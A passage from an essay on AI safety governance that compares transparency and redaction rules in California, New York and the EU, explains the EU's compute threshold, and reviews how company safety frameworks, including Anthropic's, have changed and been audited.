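| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, information that other laws protect | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Must the company explain a redaction to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No | No |
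| How long must it keep the full text? | Five years | While the model is in use, plus five years | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Who receives the full text? | Nobody automatically | Two state offices, on request | The EU's AI Office |

California requires a company to describe the "character and justification" of what it has removed. This resembles the index of withheld records that the US government produced when Protect Democracy sued for the AI framework, though the company must provide it without being sued. But no official routinely compares the description with the missing text. Developers must also report the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only in summary. If a company labelled an embarrassing test result a trade secret, the state would probably not find out unless an employee reported it or the Attorney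 General investigated.

The European code has the opposite weakness. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the company's unredacted framework. It also receives a report on each model, from which the company may remove only what national security law requires. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It need not mark what it has left out. The AI Office could serve the same role as GAO's cleared auditors in the nuclear case, but the code does not require it to tell the public whether the summary was fair.

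New York's original text would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division read almost everything, since developers could have withheld only what federal law required them to withhold. It would also have made developers record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. A law that combined these provisions with California's duty to explain each redaction would deal with most of the problem, as long as the officials had the technical staff to use their access.

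### The EU's public number

The AI Act contains a threshold that needs no redaction. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training, and then by six:

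*100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens × 6 = 9 × 10²⁴ operations*

*120 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens × 6 = 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations*

The first model falls just below the threshold and the second just above it, although they might have almost the same capabilities. To allow for this, the Act lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold that does.

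The preamble to the Act justifies using computation by calling it one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do. It says officials should adjust the threshold as technology improves and supplement it with tests of ability. It does not explain why the number is 10²⁵ rather than half or twice as much. In a Q&A published in December 2023, the Commission said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

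That is an honest reason, but it concerns which companies the rule should cover, not how much danger is acceptable. It also commits the EU, in Schauer's sense, though what it commits the EU to depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose was to cover the few most advanced models, the number should rise as ordinary models pass it. If it was to cover models as capable as GPT-4, training methods that need less computation are a reason to lower the number. The Act lets the Commission change the number, and the Commission would then have to say which purpose it had chosen, because the EU treaties require it to state reasons. Critics could dispute the answer because they can see the rule and calculate which models it covers.

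### Commitments that became weaker

Companies can change their own frameworks much more easily than the Commission can change the Act. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

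The study, which first appeared in December 2025, also found that some commitments "appear to have weakened over time, without clear justification". Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat if a company publishes neither a list of changes nor its reasons. They do not say that every loosening was wrong. The scores need some caution because they measure what companies have written down rather than what they do, and because one of the researchers had helped to design the standard that the study applied.

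Anthropic does publish a list of changes to its policy, and two of those changes show how much such a list can explain. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The policy page calls this a "minor revision" and refers readers to the changelog for details. Critics can assess the first change because Anthropic gave a reason that they can dispute. Calling the second change minor assumes the very point a critic would question, since an employee with access may be the easiest way for a government to steal a model.

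The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

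This justification is clear and could be correct, but every company can use it at the same time. Stelling and colleagues had warned that developers who measure their risk against their competitors' could all lower their standards together. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. It requires the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such a comparison, and it commits the company to describing how its safeguards compare with those of its rivals. Outsiders can judge that comparison only if the rivals publish enough about their own safeguards.

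SB 53 now requires large developers to give explanations of this kind. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification, so "to better track the threat model of concern" might satisfy it. Even so, people can hold the company to its published reason the next time it changes a threshold.

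### The audits promised at the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The promises are voluntary, and no court can enforce them. They could still be an improvement, because at present outsiders read a company's full evidence mainly when the company invites them to.

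How much the auditors achieve will depend on terms such as access and the right to publish, which METR's reviews have already tested. METR saw the redacted passages, asked questions that the company had not anticipated, and published its disagreements. An auditor with the same access but no right to publish could warn the board about a bad decision, but the public would learn only that an audit had taken place.
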